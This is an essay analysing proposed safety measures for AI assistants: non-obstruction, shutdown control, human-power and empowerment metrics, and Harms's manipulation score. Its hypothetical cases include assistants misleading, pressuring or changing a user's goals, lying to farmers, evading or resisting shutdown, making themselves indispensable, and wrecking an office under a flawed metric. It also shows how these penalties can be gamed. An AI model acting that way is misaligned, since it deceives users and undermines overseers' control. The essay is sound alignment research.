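In the two-project example, the assistant misleads Ana because that gets B done. An agent can also mislead people without that motive, because its task gives it no reason not to. Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, call such changes in what people know or believe epistemic side effects. They point out that these can make people less able to choose the right action, and may be harder to prevent than a broken vase because beliefs are largely unobservable.

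Researchers tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. A robot fetches utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and leaves before a simulated human comes in. The human can't see inside closed cupboards, hasn't watched the robot and expects everything to be where it was. Both the robot and the human lose a point for each action they take. A robot rewarded only for its own task puts everything away in the nearest cupboard, because that is quicker. A human who needs the dishes then looks in the wrong place first and loses 7 points. A simulated human who checks only one cupboard never finishes the task. The robot would have lost 4 points by putting each thing back where it came from.

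In another test, the robot takes the shortest way across the room and knocks over a wet-floor sign. The human, who can't see that the floor is wet, slips and loses 10 points. The robot would have lost 2 points by taking a detour. A true belief can also lead to harm. In one case, the robot leaves a cupboard open, and the human sees food inside, doesn't realize that it has expired, eats it and falls ill.

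Turner expects a power penalty to prevent deception mainly because it removes the motive, but the robot in the kitchen has no motive to deceive anyone. It moves the dishes to save a few steps and gains nothing from the human's false belief. The harms are small, and Turner's conjecture concerns catastrophes. Still, Klassen and colleagues give a military example in which a false belief leads someone to choose a catastrophic action, and an agent could cause such a belief just as carelessly.

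Klassen and colleagues didn't run AUP in the kitchen, but it would probably have prevented some of these accidents. If the robot couldn't stand the sign up again, knocking it over would be an irreversible physical change, which AUP might well detect using random auxiliary goals, as it does with a crate in a corner. The dishes are a harder case because the robot knows which cupboard they are in and can fetch them from either in a few steps. Moving them hardly affects the robot's own abilities but makes the task impossible for the human who checks only one cupboard.

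Klassen and colleagues say this limitation arises because AUP and relative reachability focus on the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* finds the same focus in the future-task method, which rewards an agent for remaining able to complete tasks it might receive later.

The problem also arises without any false beliefs. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that takes a tool from a shared shed and keeps it for a whole shift, long after it has stopped needing it, so other workers who need the tool have to wait. Keeping the tool doesn't change the agent's abilities, so AUP doesn't penalize it. Returning the tool would make the agent slightly less able, which AUP could penalize.

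## The case for measuring what people can achieve

Designers could measure the abilities of the people an agent affects instead of the agent's own. An assistant penalized for making Ana less able to get the project she wants would have a reason to tell her the truth. This approach is as complicated as Turner feared when he chose to measure the agent, because working out what a person could achieve requires predicting how that person will behave.

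### Non-obstruction

In 2020 Turner proposed a condition of this kind, which he called non-obstruction. Take a set S of goals that people might have. For each goal P in the set, compare how well people would do at P with the AI switched on and with it switched off:

V(P, on) ≥ V(P, off) for every goal P in S

V(P, on) is the payoff, measured by P, that people could expect if they pursued the goal P with the AI running. The AI can't see which goal people have, so it follows the same policy for every goal, while people act differently for each one. Turner represents people's behavior with a function that takes a goal and gives the plan they would follow to achieve it. The function is meant to reflect their real cognitive abilities, so V measures what people are able to achieve.

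He illustrates the condition with a small game. Without the AI, people can have donuts or dogs. If they switch it on, it alone decides between donuts, dogs and pancakes. An AI that always picks donuts obstructs anyone who prefers dogs, and one that always picks pancakes obstructs anyone who prefers donuts or dogs. To satisfy the condition for a broad set of goals, an AI has to leave the outcome partly up to people, for example by giving them money and then shutting itself down.

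The condition applies to every goal separately, so a gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another. If it is met, people's average ability doesn't fall either, under any weighting of the goals in S. Turner connected this with his earlier conjecture that if an AI doesn't obstruct a broad enough set of goals, it isn't taking power from people, so it probably isn't catastrophic.

Turner also used the idea to define manipulation. Suppose someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up buying blue ones, and would have bought blue ones whatever preferences they had started with. Turner thinks the AI has probably manipulated this person. This is the same kind of pressure the salesman applied with the extended warranty. Turner claims that non-obstruction rules out all harmful manipulation by definition, because manipulation that leaves people worse off by any goal in S violates the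 inequality.

For Ana, let S contain the two projects, and suppose that a switched-off assistant is the same as a silent one. Each project then has a value of 0.95 with the assistant off. Misinformation lowers both values to 0.23, while pressure lowers A's to 0.10 and B's to 0.90. The assistant obstructs her in both cases, and this shows up whatever auxiliary goals are chosen for the assistant.

It is less clear whether goal change counts as obstruction. If we assume Ana still wants A when she chooses, she gets it 95% of the time, so the assistant hasn't obstructed her. If we assume she wants A before the message but allow the message to change her goal, she gets A only 14% of the time. Turner seems to intend the second reading, since he describes manipulative agents as tricking people into outcomes they wouldn't endorse on reflection. But the inequality is compatible with both readings,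 and a designer who used the first would miss goal change.

### Control over shutdown

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) studies non-obstruction in a mathematical model of shutdown. In the model, an AI acts, a person decides whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI then decides whether to comply. The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It might steer the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or open a new window when they do.

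An AI is obedient if it always shuts down when the person asks. A person is vigilant if they ask the AI to shut down whenever, given what they know, letting it continue would be worse for them on average than stopping it. Carey and Everitt proved that an AI is obedient and keeps the person vigilant if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the person's values and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact.

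One direction of the proof is intuitive. If the person always stops the AI when it is worse than shutdown, and the AI always stops when told to, the person does at least as well as they would with the AI shut down. This remains true after their values change, provided they stay vigilant. For the other direction, suppose the AI sometimes disobeys or lulls the person into missing a problem. Values can be chosen that make that single lapse arbitrarily harmful, so the AI obstructs anyone with those values. The theorem partly confirms Michael Dennis's conjecture, made in a comment to Turner, that corrigibility might be the only way for an AI to be non-obstructive. In Turner's usage, a corrigible AI lets people correct it and doesn't manipulate them.

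Carey and Everitt also show that an AI can do what people want and still take control away from them. Their manipulate-invert chatbot manipulates the user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. It knows the user's values, so it shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's expected value to the user is −1, compared with 0 for shutting down, and it becomes obstructive. An observer who checked only the user's original goals would find nothing wrong.

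This is good evidence that non-obstruction captures something important about control, but weaker evidence for Turner's claim about manipulation. Vigilance concerns only the decision to shut the AI down. Carey and Everitt find that even under a stricter standard than non-obstruction, an AI could influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it did enough good as well. For example, a vigilant person would not shut down an AI that cured cancer but also manipulated people into giving it more computing power, because the person would still be better off on balance.

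The weakness arises because the condition compares having the AI with not having it, counting all of the AI's effects together. Suppose Ana's office is so short of staff that, without the assistant, either project would have only an 8% chance of going ahead. An assistant that does the paperwork and presses her into B leaves her with a 10% chance of getting A if she wants it and a 90% chance of getting B if she wants that. Both are above 8%, so the assistant satisfies the condition, although it could have done the same paperwork and let her choose. It would fail the condition if the baseline were a helpful assistant that doesn't press her, but then somebody has to decide how helpful that baseline assistant would be.

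An AI could also make itself indispensable. If shutting it down would cause enough damage, a vigilant person never needs to request shutdown, because even an AI that behaves badly can be better than that damage. Carey and Everitt close this loophole by adding caution, the requirement that people can always shut the AI down without ending up below some neutral level, which non-obstruction alone doesn't guarantee. They suggest that AUP might help, since it favours actions with small or reversible effects. A power penalty could thus limit the damage from shutdown even if it does little against persuasion.

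Nobody can yet check vigilance or caution directly, because both definitions refer to the person's true values. Carey and Everitt point out that designers who knew those values could build an AI to maximize them, and would have much less need for instructions.

### When people choose worse than expected

Joe Collman, who had earlier questioned the logic of Turner's conjecture, also doubted that non-obstruction was what people should want. He worried partly about the function that predicts how people would pursue each goal. If it predicts that they will choose well, the AI may put them in a position where good choices lead to good results but mistakes lead to disaster. The AI would satisfy the condition as calculated, but people would have no guarantee if they made a mistake.

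Suppose the assistant replaces Ana's simple choice with a long form. A careful expert would always fill it in correctly, but Ana gets the project she wants only 40% of the time. A calculation that assumes an expert would show her ability rising from 0.95 to 1, when it has actually fallen to 0.40. The assistant hasn't told her anything false, and a designer who checked only the calculation would think it had helped her.

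Collman's other main objection was that the condition could forbid useful information. For example, suppose people don't yet know whether they want P or Q. Their current plan is excellent for Q but only 40% as good for P as it could be. The AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for Q and far better for P. Most people would want to hear about it, but a strictly non-obstructive AI can't tell them, because adopting it would leave them slightly worse off if their goal turned out to be Q.

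He thought cases like this would be common, because people left to themselves may make large mistakes that favor one narrow goal. For example, they might rush to build a perfect world for fans of 1980s hairstyles and regret it later. An AI that must do at least as well for every goal in S would have to serve those fans as well as that world does. It might even have to lock that world in before people have had time to reconsider.

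Turner replied that he meant the condition as a way to understand why people want corrigible AI, never as a rule for an AI to follow. He compared using it as a design to using Kepler's laws as a plan for getting to the moon. He also argued that if people pursue their goals terribly, an AI that lets them correct it won't produce good outcomes. His reply is a fair defense of the concept, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to train or test an assistant, because any calculation of human ability requires a prediction of what people will do.

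After discussing the problem with Collman, Turner accepted that the exact inequality was too strict and suggested a margin, such as requiring the AI to leave people with at least 98% of the value they could have attained without it, for every goal in S. Collman agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. The plan that is 99% as good for Q becomes acceptable, and so does a long period of reflection, since even a few thousand years of thinking probably wouldn't reduce what people could eventually achieve by 2%. In Ana's case the threshold is 0.931, so misinformation and pressure still fail for both projects.

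A margin creates a problem when there are many AIs. If 35 assistants each reduce people's remaining ability to achieve some goal by 2%, people lose slightly more than half of that ability, even though every assistant has stayed within its limit. Turner acknowledged that non-obstruction has this problem with groups of agents, as power penalties do.

### Counting the goals a person can reach

Non-obstruction gives a yes or a no for each goal. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) instead combine a person's chances of attaining many goals into one number. They want an AI whose only task is to increase this number, but designers could also use the number to set a limit or a penalty.

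Heitzig and Potham treat a goal as something that either happens or doesn't, such as project A going ahead. For each possible goal, the AI estimates the chance that the person would attain it if they pursued it. The estimate uses a model of how the person would really behave, including their habits, mistakes and beliefs about what others will do. Heitzig and Potham don't have the AI try to find out which goal the person actually has, because people's goals change and behaviour alone can't reveal them with certainty.

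The AI then squares each chance, adds up the squares and takes the logarithm to base 2:

power = log₂ (sum over goals g of (chance of attaining g)²)

The logarithm expresses power in bits, the number of yes-or-no choices that would give the same freedom. Someone who can secure any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits. The logarithm also lets us add the power from independent choices, so someone who can choose any of eight dinners and any of four films has 3 + 2 = 5 bits.

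Squaring gives reliable abilities more weight. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2 and a power of 1 bit. Someone who can choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two outcomes, can attain any of four outcomes with probability 1/2. This person's sum would also be 2 without squaring, but squaring reduces it to 1, which gives a power of 0 bits.

Their later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives the formula from a list of requirements. For instance, a goal that the person can't reach must add nothing to their power, and moving some chance of success from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one must increase it. These requirements imply that the exponent is greater than 1, but not that it is 2. The argument for 2 is symmetry. With k possible outcomes, a person has log₂ k bits if they fully control which one happens,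 and 0 bits if the outcome is fixed whatever they do. If chance alone decides, each goal has probability 1/k, and an exponent of 2 gives −log₂ k bits. With two outcomes, these values are 1, 0 and −1.

The table applies the formula to Ana, counting only the two projects as possible goals and leaving out the later paper's discount for delay. That paper also requires every state of the world to fulfil at least one of the person's possible goals. Power, which could otherwise be negative, then can't fall below zero because some goal is always already attained.

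| Message | Gets A if she wants A | Gets B if she wants B | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.805 | 0.85 |
| Misinformation | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.106 | −3.24 |
| Pressure | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.820 | −0.29 |
| Goal change | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.805 | 0.85 |

Misinformation has by far the worst result, −3.24 bits, compared with −1 bit for someone with no control. Heitzig and Potham give −1 as the minimum for two outcomes, but that assumes the person does at least as well as chance. Ana does worse than chance because she believes that each project is the other. She could raise her power to −1 bit by ignoring her own judgment and tossing a coin.

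Pressure looks mild because the formula adds the goals together. Ana can hardly ever get A when she wants it, but she can nearly always get B when she wants that, and squaring gives most of the weight to B. Pressing her harder can even raise her measured power. If the assistant made her pick B half the time whatever she wanted, her power would be −1 bit. At 90% it would be −0.29, and at 100% it would be 0. This follows from the requirement that power increases when chances of success move towards the more attainable goal. That requirement is sensible when somebody is choosing between reliable and unreliable means, but here it rewards the assistant for overriding her preference thoroughly. Non-obstruction does better here because it counts the fall in her chance of getting A, from 0.95 to 0.10, separately.

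Changing Ana's goal doesn't affect the formula's result. The formula uses her chance of getting A if she wants A and her chance of getting B if she wants B, regardless of which she actually wants. Heitzig and Potham designed it this way so that the AI wouldn't depend on guesses about people's goals. The later paper mentions a compromise in which the AI learns what people probably want and gives those goals more weight, but this wouldn't help Ana. Her chance is 0.95 for both projects, so every set of weights gives the same result before and after the message.

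An assistant that is rewarded for B would exploit this gap. Suppose the designers deduct 0.1 from its reward for every bit of power that Ana loses. Its expected net reward is then 0.36 for misinformation, 0.79 for pressure, 0.05 for silence and 0.86 for goal change. The assistant would therefore persuade her to want something else, whereas without the deduction it would have pressured her. It would make the same choice at any deduction above about 0.035 per bit. Heitzig and Potham's AI wouldn't have this motive, because it gets no reward for B. But it would also have no reason to avoid changing her goals as a side effect of helping her with something else.

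### Influence without success

Older work on assisting people uses empowerment, which measures a person's control over the future without referring to their goals. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry into the future state of the world, so someone whose every action leads to a distinguishable result has a lot of it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows why empowerment isn't enough to protect people from misinformation.

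They consider an interface through which a person attains either of two goals 90% of the time, and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. The outcome gives an observer 0.9 bits of information about which goal the person was pursuing. If the connections are swapped, so that pursuing each goal brings about the other, the observer still learns 0.9 bits because the outcomes distinguish the goals just as well, but the person's chance of success falls from 90% to zero. Swapping the labels on Ana's projects has a similar effect. If she always believed the false labels, her choice would be as informative about her goal as before, but she would get the wrong project 95% of the time.

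Empowerment can also favour useless influence. In one constructed case, a robot can either let a person achieve any of four goals or block all four and give the person a board of seven switches to play with. Over three steps, the board provides 9 bits of empowerment, while letting the person achieve the goals provides about 3.7. A robot that maximizes empowerment therefore chooses the board.

Information is better than Heitzig and Potham's measure at detecting pressure. If Ana picks B with probability 0.9 whatever she wants, her choice contains no information about her goal. When the assistant is silent, her choice contains about 0.71 bits. A designer who tracked both quantities would notice misinformation from the fall in her chances and pressure from the loss of information, but would still miss goal change if they used the goal she had when she chose. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues don't propose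 any of their measures as a safe objective alone, and they found that the measures often disagree even in environments without such problems. In 1,000 randomly generated environments, the state with the most empowerment was also the one whose outcomes revealed most about the person's goal only 57.8% of the time.

### False beliefs that help

In Ana's case, the assistant would reduce her power most by misinforming her. But Heitzig and Potham found that an AI built to increase people's power might sometimes give them false beliefs about one another, if the truth would lead them to act in ways that left them all less able to reach their goals.

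Suppose two farmers share a well that will run dry if both take as much as they can. Each would hold back if she believed the other would, but each correctly expects the other to take too much. An AI could falsely tell each farmer that her neighbour is planning to hold back. Both then hold back and the well lasts, so the lie has increased their measured power, because each can achieve more of what she might want to do with her land.

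Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable, since it happens only when total human power increases. Someone who thinks deception is wrong mainly because it makes people less capable might accept it. But the farmers would depend on the lie and on an AI that keeps telling it. If one of them found out, both might trust their neighbours less than before.

The researchers suggest adding a penalty to the AI's objective for the gap between what people believe others will do and what the AI's model predicts they will do. The AI would then lose reward for misleading the farmers and would have a reason to share its predictions. The penalty covers only beliefs about what other people will do. False beliefs about what a project involves or when a train leaves aren't penalized directly, but they usually reduce a person's chances and so lower measured power anyway. The penalty also compares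 people's beliefs with the AI's predictions rather than the facts, so if the model were wrong about the farmers and they were right, the AI would gain by talking them out of a true belief.

The measure depends on the same model of behaviour. If the AI wrongly predicted that Ana would see through the false labels, it would calculate her power as 0.85 bits instead of −3.24 and see no harm in sending them. Collman has the same worry about the assumed policy. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking" about how people behave.

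How finely the designers divide the possible goals can also distort the result. Suppose they split B into four goals, one for each season in which it could start, and leave A as one, and that Ana can choose the season whenever she picks B. The same pressure towards B then lowers her power from 2.17 bits to 1.70, a loss of 0.47 bits instead of 1.14.

Dependence raises a further problem, similar to Carey and Everitt's loophole about indispensable AI. If an AI makes people much more capable, it counts those capabilities as theirs, and shutting it down would take them away. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, such an AI would usually let people pause it but would probably disable a button that destroyed it. They suggest making the AI plan as though it might break down or turn against people at any moment, which would give it a reason to leave them with abilities that don't depend on it.

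So far there is little experimental evidence on this. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small gridworld where a locked door stood between a simulated human and the human's goal. The robot didn't know the goal. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. That is encouraging for an agent rewarded only for human power, but the task didn't involve persuading anyone.

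### People the assistant doesn't serve

An assistant that protects its user's abilities may still reduce other people's. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, tested this in gridworlds with an assistant, a user and a bystander. The user and the bystander weren't competing, because each got a reward for reaching the goal and both could stand on the goal square at once. The assistant tried to increase only the user's control over future states. In one level it did this by pushing a box into a corridor, which blocked the bystander's way.

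To check that this wasn't a quirk of a few hand-made levels, Yang and colleagues randomly generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. Some assistants had to push boxes themselves, while others could move any box from a distance or freeze the bystander. An assistant that maximized the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than an assistant that acted at random did in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities.

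An assistant that inferred the user's goal and pursued it was generally worse for bystanders than the empowerment-maximizing assistant. When it could freeze people, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts. Yang and colleagues suspect that it treated the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to do this, because it calculated the user's options assuming that the bystander would move at random.

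These assistants blocked corridors and froze people, but couldn't mislead anyone. They also used information-based empowerment rather than Heitzig and Potham's measure. Still, the incentive doesn't depend on physical interference. If designers penalized Ana's assistant only for reducing her abilities, it could still misinform her colleagues without penalty whenever that left her abilities unchanged.

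Yang and colleagues added the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. The researchers gave both people equal weight and note that there is no obviously correct way to choose the weights. With more bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

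Heitzig and Potham's method of combining people's power gives extra weight to those with the least. When the inequality parameter is 1 and two people each start with 1 bit of power, no gain to one can make up for reducing the other to 0. But large enough gains to two such people would outweigh the loss, and protecting one person against gains to a thousand others would require a parameter of about 10. Designers would have to choose the parameter before the assistant met any of the people concerned.

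## The case for protecting people's goals as well

The goal-change message leaves Ana's measured ability the same, even though her original project usually loses. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2024 that a measure of people's power therefore needs a separate term to protect their goals.

Harms wanted a mathematical definition of a corrigible AI, and he started from the idea that such an AI makes people more powerful. He pointed out that an AI with this aim would have no aversion to brainwashing people, since its score doesn't depend on which goals they have. Suppose a treatment would make Ana so single-minded that she never again picked the wrong project by mistake, but would also leave her wanting B. An AI rewarded only for her power would give her the treatment to make her more reliable, because the loss of her old goal wouldn't lower its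 score.

### Power as the effect of a person's values

Harms measures power by how much a person's values affect the world through the person's actions. His formula uses two sets of values, v and v′, drawn separately from a fixed distribution of possible values:

power = average of [v(outcome if the person has values v′ but acts on v) − v(outcome if the person has values v′ and acts on v′)]

Here v(outcome) is how good the outcome is according to v. The person's real values are v′ in both halves, so the only difference is which values they act on. If acting on v makes the outcome much better according to v, the person's actions matter and their power is high.

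Harms illustrates this with Queen Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the other foods 5% of the time. Her careless servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other foods 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability 0.645 and each of the others with probability 0.1775, for an average value of 44.5. If she ordered according to randomly chosen values instead, each food would be equally likely, and the average would be 13.3. Her power, for these values, is the difference between the two averages, about 31. With servants who always brought what she ordered, it would be about 57.

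Now suppose the servants can tell from Alice's body language what she really wants, and always bring it no matter what she orders. She eats better than ever, but her power is zero, because her orders no longer make any difference. Harms wanted this result because servants who ignore orders are a danger to anyone who might order them to stop.

The two-project example is simpler because the outcome depends only on what Ana picks. The project she wants has a value of 1 and the other has a value of 0, and her goal is equally likely to be A or B. When the assistant is silent, acting on her goal achieves it with probability 0.95, while acting on a randomly drawn goal achieves hers with probability 0.5, so her power is the difference, 0.45. Misinformation lowers it to 0.23 − 0.5, or −0.27. Pressure lowers it to zero, because she picks B equally often whichever goal she acts on. Pressing her harder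 can't raise it again, although it could under Heitzig and Potham's sum of squares.

A reader had asked Harms why the AI wouldn't make Alice order pizza every day if pizza was the easiest thing to provide. Harms replied that if she orders pizza whatever her values are, the two halves of the formula are equal and she has no power.

The distribution has to be fixed, because otherwise the AI could raise people's measured power by changing which values they were likely to have. Suppose the formula used Ana's actual goals. She is certain to want A at first, so v and v′ would always be the same and her power would be zero. The goal-change message, which leaves her wanting B with probability 0.9 and A with probability 0.1, would raise her power to 0.16. Making her goals completely unpredictable would raise it to 0.45. Harms therefore fixes the distribution in advance, with more weight on simpler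 values.

### The manipulation score

With a fixed distribution, the goal-change message leaves Ana's power at 0.45. Harms therefore added a second quantity, the similarity between the values people would have under the AI's policy and the values they would have if the AI did nothing. Similarity is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. He combined it with any loss of power:

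manipulation = (1 + loss of power) / similarity − 1

A gain in power counts as zero loss, so an AI can't make up for changing people's values by empowering them. Harms combined the terms this way because he didn't know how many units of power a given change in values should be worth.

Overlap is one simple measure of similarity. To calculate it, we take the smaller of each goal's two probabilities and add these up. Ana wants A with probability 1 if the assistant is silent and 0.1 after the goal-change message, so the overlap is 0.1.

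| Message | Ana's power | Loss of power | Similarity | Manipulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Misinformation | −0.27 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Pressure | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Goal change | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Honest conversation that changes her goal | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 |

Unlike Heitzig and Potham's measure, this score registers all three kinds of influence. If the designers multiplied the score by 2 and subtracted the result from the assistant's reward for getting B done, the assistant would do best by staying silent. Any multiplier above about 1.9 would have this effect.

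The size of the score for goal change shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends heavily on how similarity is measured. Harms's example uses Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If Ana had a 1% chance of wanting B even without the assistant, the goal-change message would score about 8 using overlap and about 45 using the measure in Harms's example.

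For the AI's overall objective, Harms multiplied the gain in people's power by the similarity of their values. This protects goals less reliably than the manipulation score does. The goal-change message doesn't change Ana's power, so the product is 0 × 0.1 = 0, the same score the assistant would get for staying silent. If the assistant were going to reduce her power by 0.2 anyway, changing her goal would shrink the penalty from 0.2 to 0.02. The product discourages brainwashing only when the AI is also making people more powerful.

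### Honest conversations get the same score

The last row of the table shows the main objection to the similarity term. Suppose the assistant answers Ana's questions about both projects truthfully, without trying to steer her, and she comes to care about people she had never considered, whom B would help. If she ends up wanting B with probability 0.9, the score is 9, the same as if the assistant had worn her down with flattery.

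Harms saw this from the start. He thought the term would discourage an AI even from talking to people about the history of philosophy, and might lead it to brainwash people into unlearning what they had learned from the conversation. In Ana's case, after the honest conversation, the assistant could bring its score back to zero by making her want A again. Harms used the term as a stopgap because he didn't know a better one.

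Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make AI with brain-like motivations safe, thought Harms had understated the problem. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he objected that even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that the term covers only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI could tell him the store was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much he cared about pigs by telling him harrowing stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his claim. He still didn't think the term would help with the kind of AI he studies, because he has no good idea how to train such an AI to respect so abstract a distinction.

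The reply does work for much ordinary advice. If Ana wants A only because she thinks it will save the office money, and the accounts show that B will save more, she can change her mind about the project without changing her terminal values, so showing her the accounts would score zero. But the assistant has to know why she wanted A. If she wanted it out of loyalty to the colleague who proposed it, the same change of mind might score 9.

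The pig example is harder because the stories could be true. Someone who eats pork might be glad to have heard them, or might feel that the AI had manipulated their emotions. The similarity term penalizes the change in either case. Byrnes thinks people call an interaction counsel or manipulation partly based on whether they approve of it. He argues that penalties on an agent's impact can't separate the two either, since good advice and manipulation can both have large effects on what a person does later.

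### What people would have wanted anyway

Harms's baseline, an AI that does nothing, causes another problem when someone else is trying to change people's values. Suppose a lobbyist will persuade Ana to want B with probability 0.9 unless the assistant warns her about him. If it warns her, she will certainly still want A. Her goals with and without the warning overlap by only 0.1, so warning her scores 9 and saying nothing scores 0.

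A reader raised this objection, adding that the AI apparently couldn't defend people even if they asked it to. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, because the AI couldn't even let people use its general-purpose tools, such as a fortress, to keep manipulators out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate people on behalf of those who would otherwise have manipulated them. For example, if the assistant's other work had kept Ana too busy to meet the lobbyist, it could make his case for him to bring her closer to how she would have been if it had done nothing.

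Over a long period, the baseline can also include other AIs, because people whose AI did nothing would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have gradually changed their values, the original AI would have an incentive to change them in the same way.

Harms suggested making the comparison over one short time step. Suppose that each minute the AI has a minuscule chance of freezing for that minute, and otherwise behaves normally. The baseline is then what people would want if it froze now, which is nearly always what they already want. Such an AI could build the fortress on request, because freezing for a minute during construction would hardly affect anyone's values. This is true even though, over many years, people with a fortress would develop different values from people without one.

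But this also gives slow manipulation a much lower total score. Suppose the assistant changes Ana's goal over 90 conversations, each of which lowers the probability that she wants A by 0.01. At each step the overlap is 0.99 and the score is about 0.01. The scores add up to about 0.9, a tenth of the score for making the whole change at once, though she ends up just as likely to want B.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) compares how a person's preferences develop under the AI's policy with how they would develop under a baseline policy. It proposes a limit on the shift in any single step and a budget for the cumulative shift. A budget of 0.2 would stop Ana's assistant after about 20 of the 90 conversations. For education, it suggests using a human tutor as the baseline rather than silence, which would allow for the fact that good teaching changes people. That seems an improvement on Harms's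 baseline, but somebody has to choose the tutor, and an honest conversation still uses as much of the budget as a manipulative one with the same result.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), researchers had already tried penalizing changes in simulated users' preferences. Without a penalty, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region of the possible range. A short-sighted recommender had a similar but much weaker effect. The researchers judged a recommender by how well its choices would have suited users with their initial preferences and users whose preferences had shifted naturally. They found initial evidence that designers could train and assess recommenders with such a penalty even without observing preferences directly.

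They used simulated users because, with real people, they would have needed a learned model to estimate preferences, and errors in that model would have been hard to separate from faults in the measures. The experiment suggests that designers can use this kind of comparison in practice, but it doesn't show that the comparison can distinguish a user who has learned something from one the recommender has manipulated.

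### An approved amount of influence

A reader of Harms's proposal suggested letting the instruction determine how much influence is acceptable. Someone who asks an AI to teach them philosophy expects to change their mind about some things. The AI shouldn't go out of its way to prevent this, but it shouldn't choose its explanations to push them towards a particular view. It could consider the simple ways of carrying out the instruction, estimate how much each would affect the person's values, and avoid those with an unusually large effect.

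Harms found the idea promising but worried about how an AI might use its allowance. He imagined a propagandist who gives resources to any AI that brainwashes its users into holding certain values. An AI told to teach philosophy could use its whole allowance on a deal with the propagandist. The reader answered that both the kind and the amount of influence should be typical of the task. He added that the AI perhaps shouldn't refuse every such deal on its own, since a smoker might be happy to hear that an insurance company would pay him to quit.

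This is closer to how people judge one another. A philosophy teacher may change a student's values considerably, but a plumber who did so during a repair would seem sinister. However, the approach requires examples of normal behaviour for each task, and normal behaviour can be a low standard, as it is for salesmen. If people already got most of their advice from manipulative AI systems, manipulation would count as normal too.

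Another reader complained that the similarity term undermined much of the appeal of corrigibility, which was supposed to spare designers from having to understand human values. The reader asked how designers could stop an AI from manipulating values they don't understand. Harms conceded that his formula requires the AI to develop at least a rough understanding of people's values, so that it can avoid changing them. But he still hoped designers wouldn't have to write down a theory of those values beforehand.

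The concession matters because an AI with a mistaken model could manipulate people without detecting it. If the assistant wrongly believed that Ana already wanted B with probability 0.9, it would calculate a similarity of 1 for the goal-change message and a manipulation score of zero.

Harms trusted examples more than formulas. The same reader worried that the examples would reflect several different ideas of manipulation, and that which one the AI learned would depend on luck. Harms accepted that the examples would be mixed at first. He proposed choosing uncontroversial cases from a narrow set of familiar tasks, training the AI to be passive in any other situation, and then gradually relaxing these limits. He expected an early version to learn many wrong lessons from the examples, but hoped that a cautious set-up would make it do too little rather than too much.

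### The sign error

In 2025 Harms reported a much more basic mistake in his measure of power. Simplify the formula by assuming that people's actions reveal exactly which values they are acting on, and that the AI is capable enough to bring about any outcome it chooses. Write f(values, action) for the outcome it brings about, given a person's real values and the values on which they act. The formula becomes:

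power = average of [v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′))]

Harms had expected an AI that maximized this to be obedient. To make the first half large, the AI should do what the person asks for through their actions. He thought it could do little to make the second half small, because v′ carries no information about v, so the AI wouldn't know which outcomes are bad according to v.

But the AI can check whether the person's real values match their actions. They usually differ in the first half, because v and v′ are drawn separately, and always match in the second. The AI can therefore obey people when the two differ and, when they match, make the world as bad as possible according to the widest range of values. It doesn't need to know v to do this, because some outcomes are terrible by almost any standard. If v and v′ match in the first half too, the two halves are equal and cancel, so the damage doesn't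 count against the AI there either.

For example, suppose Ana's assistant can also wreck the office, which is worth −1 to her whichever project she wants. The project she wants is still worth 1 and the other 0, and she makes no mistakes. With two equally likely goals, v and v′ differ half the time.

| Assistant | v and v′ differ | v and v′ are the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always does what Ana's actions ask | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 |
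| Wrecks the office when her actions match her values | 1 − (−1) = 2 | −1 − (−1) = 0 | 1 |

The assistant that wrecks the office gets twice the score. In real life, Ana's actions match her values, so the assistant would wreck the office every time. Almost all the cases in which it obeys her are hypothetical ones used to calculate the score.

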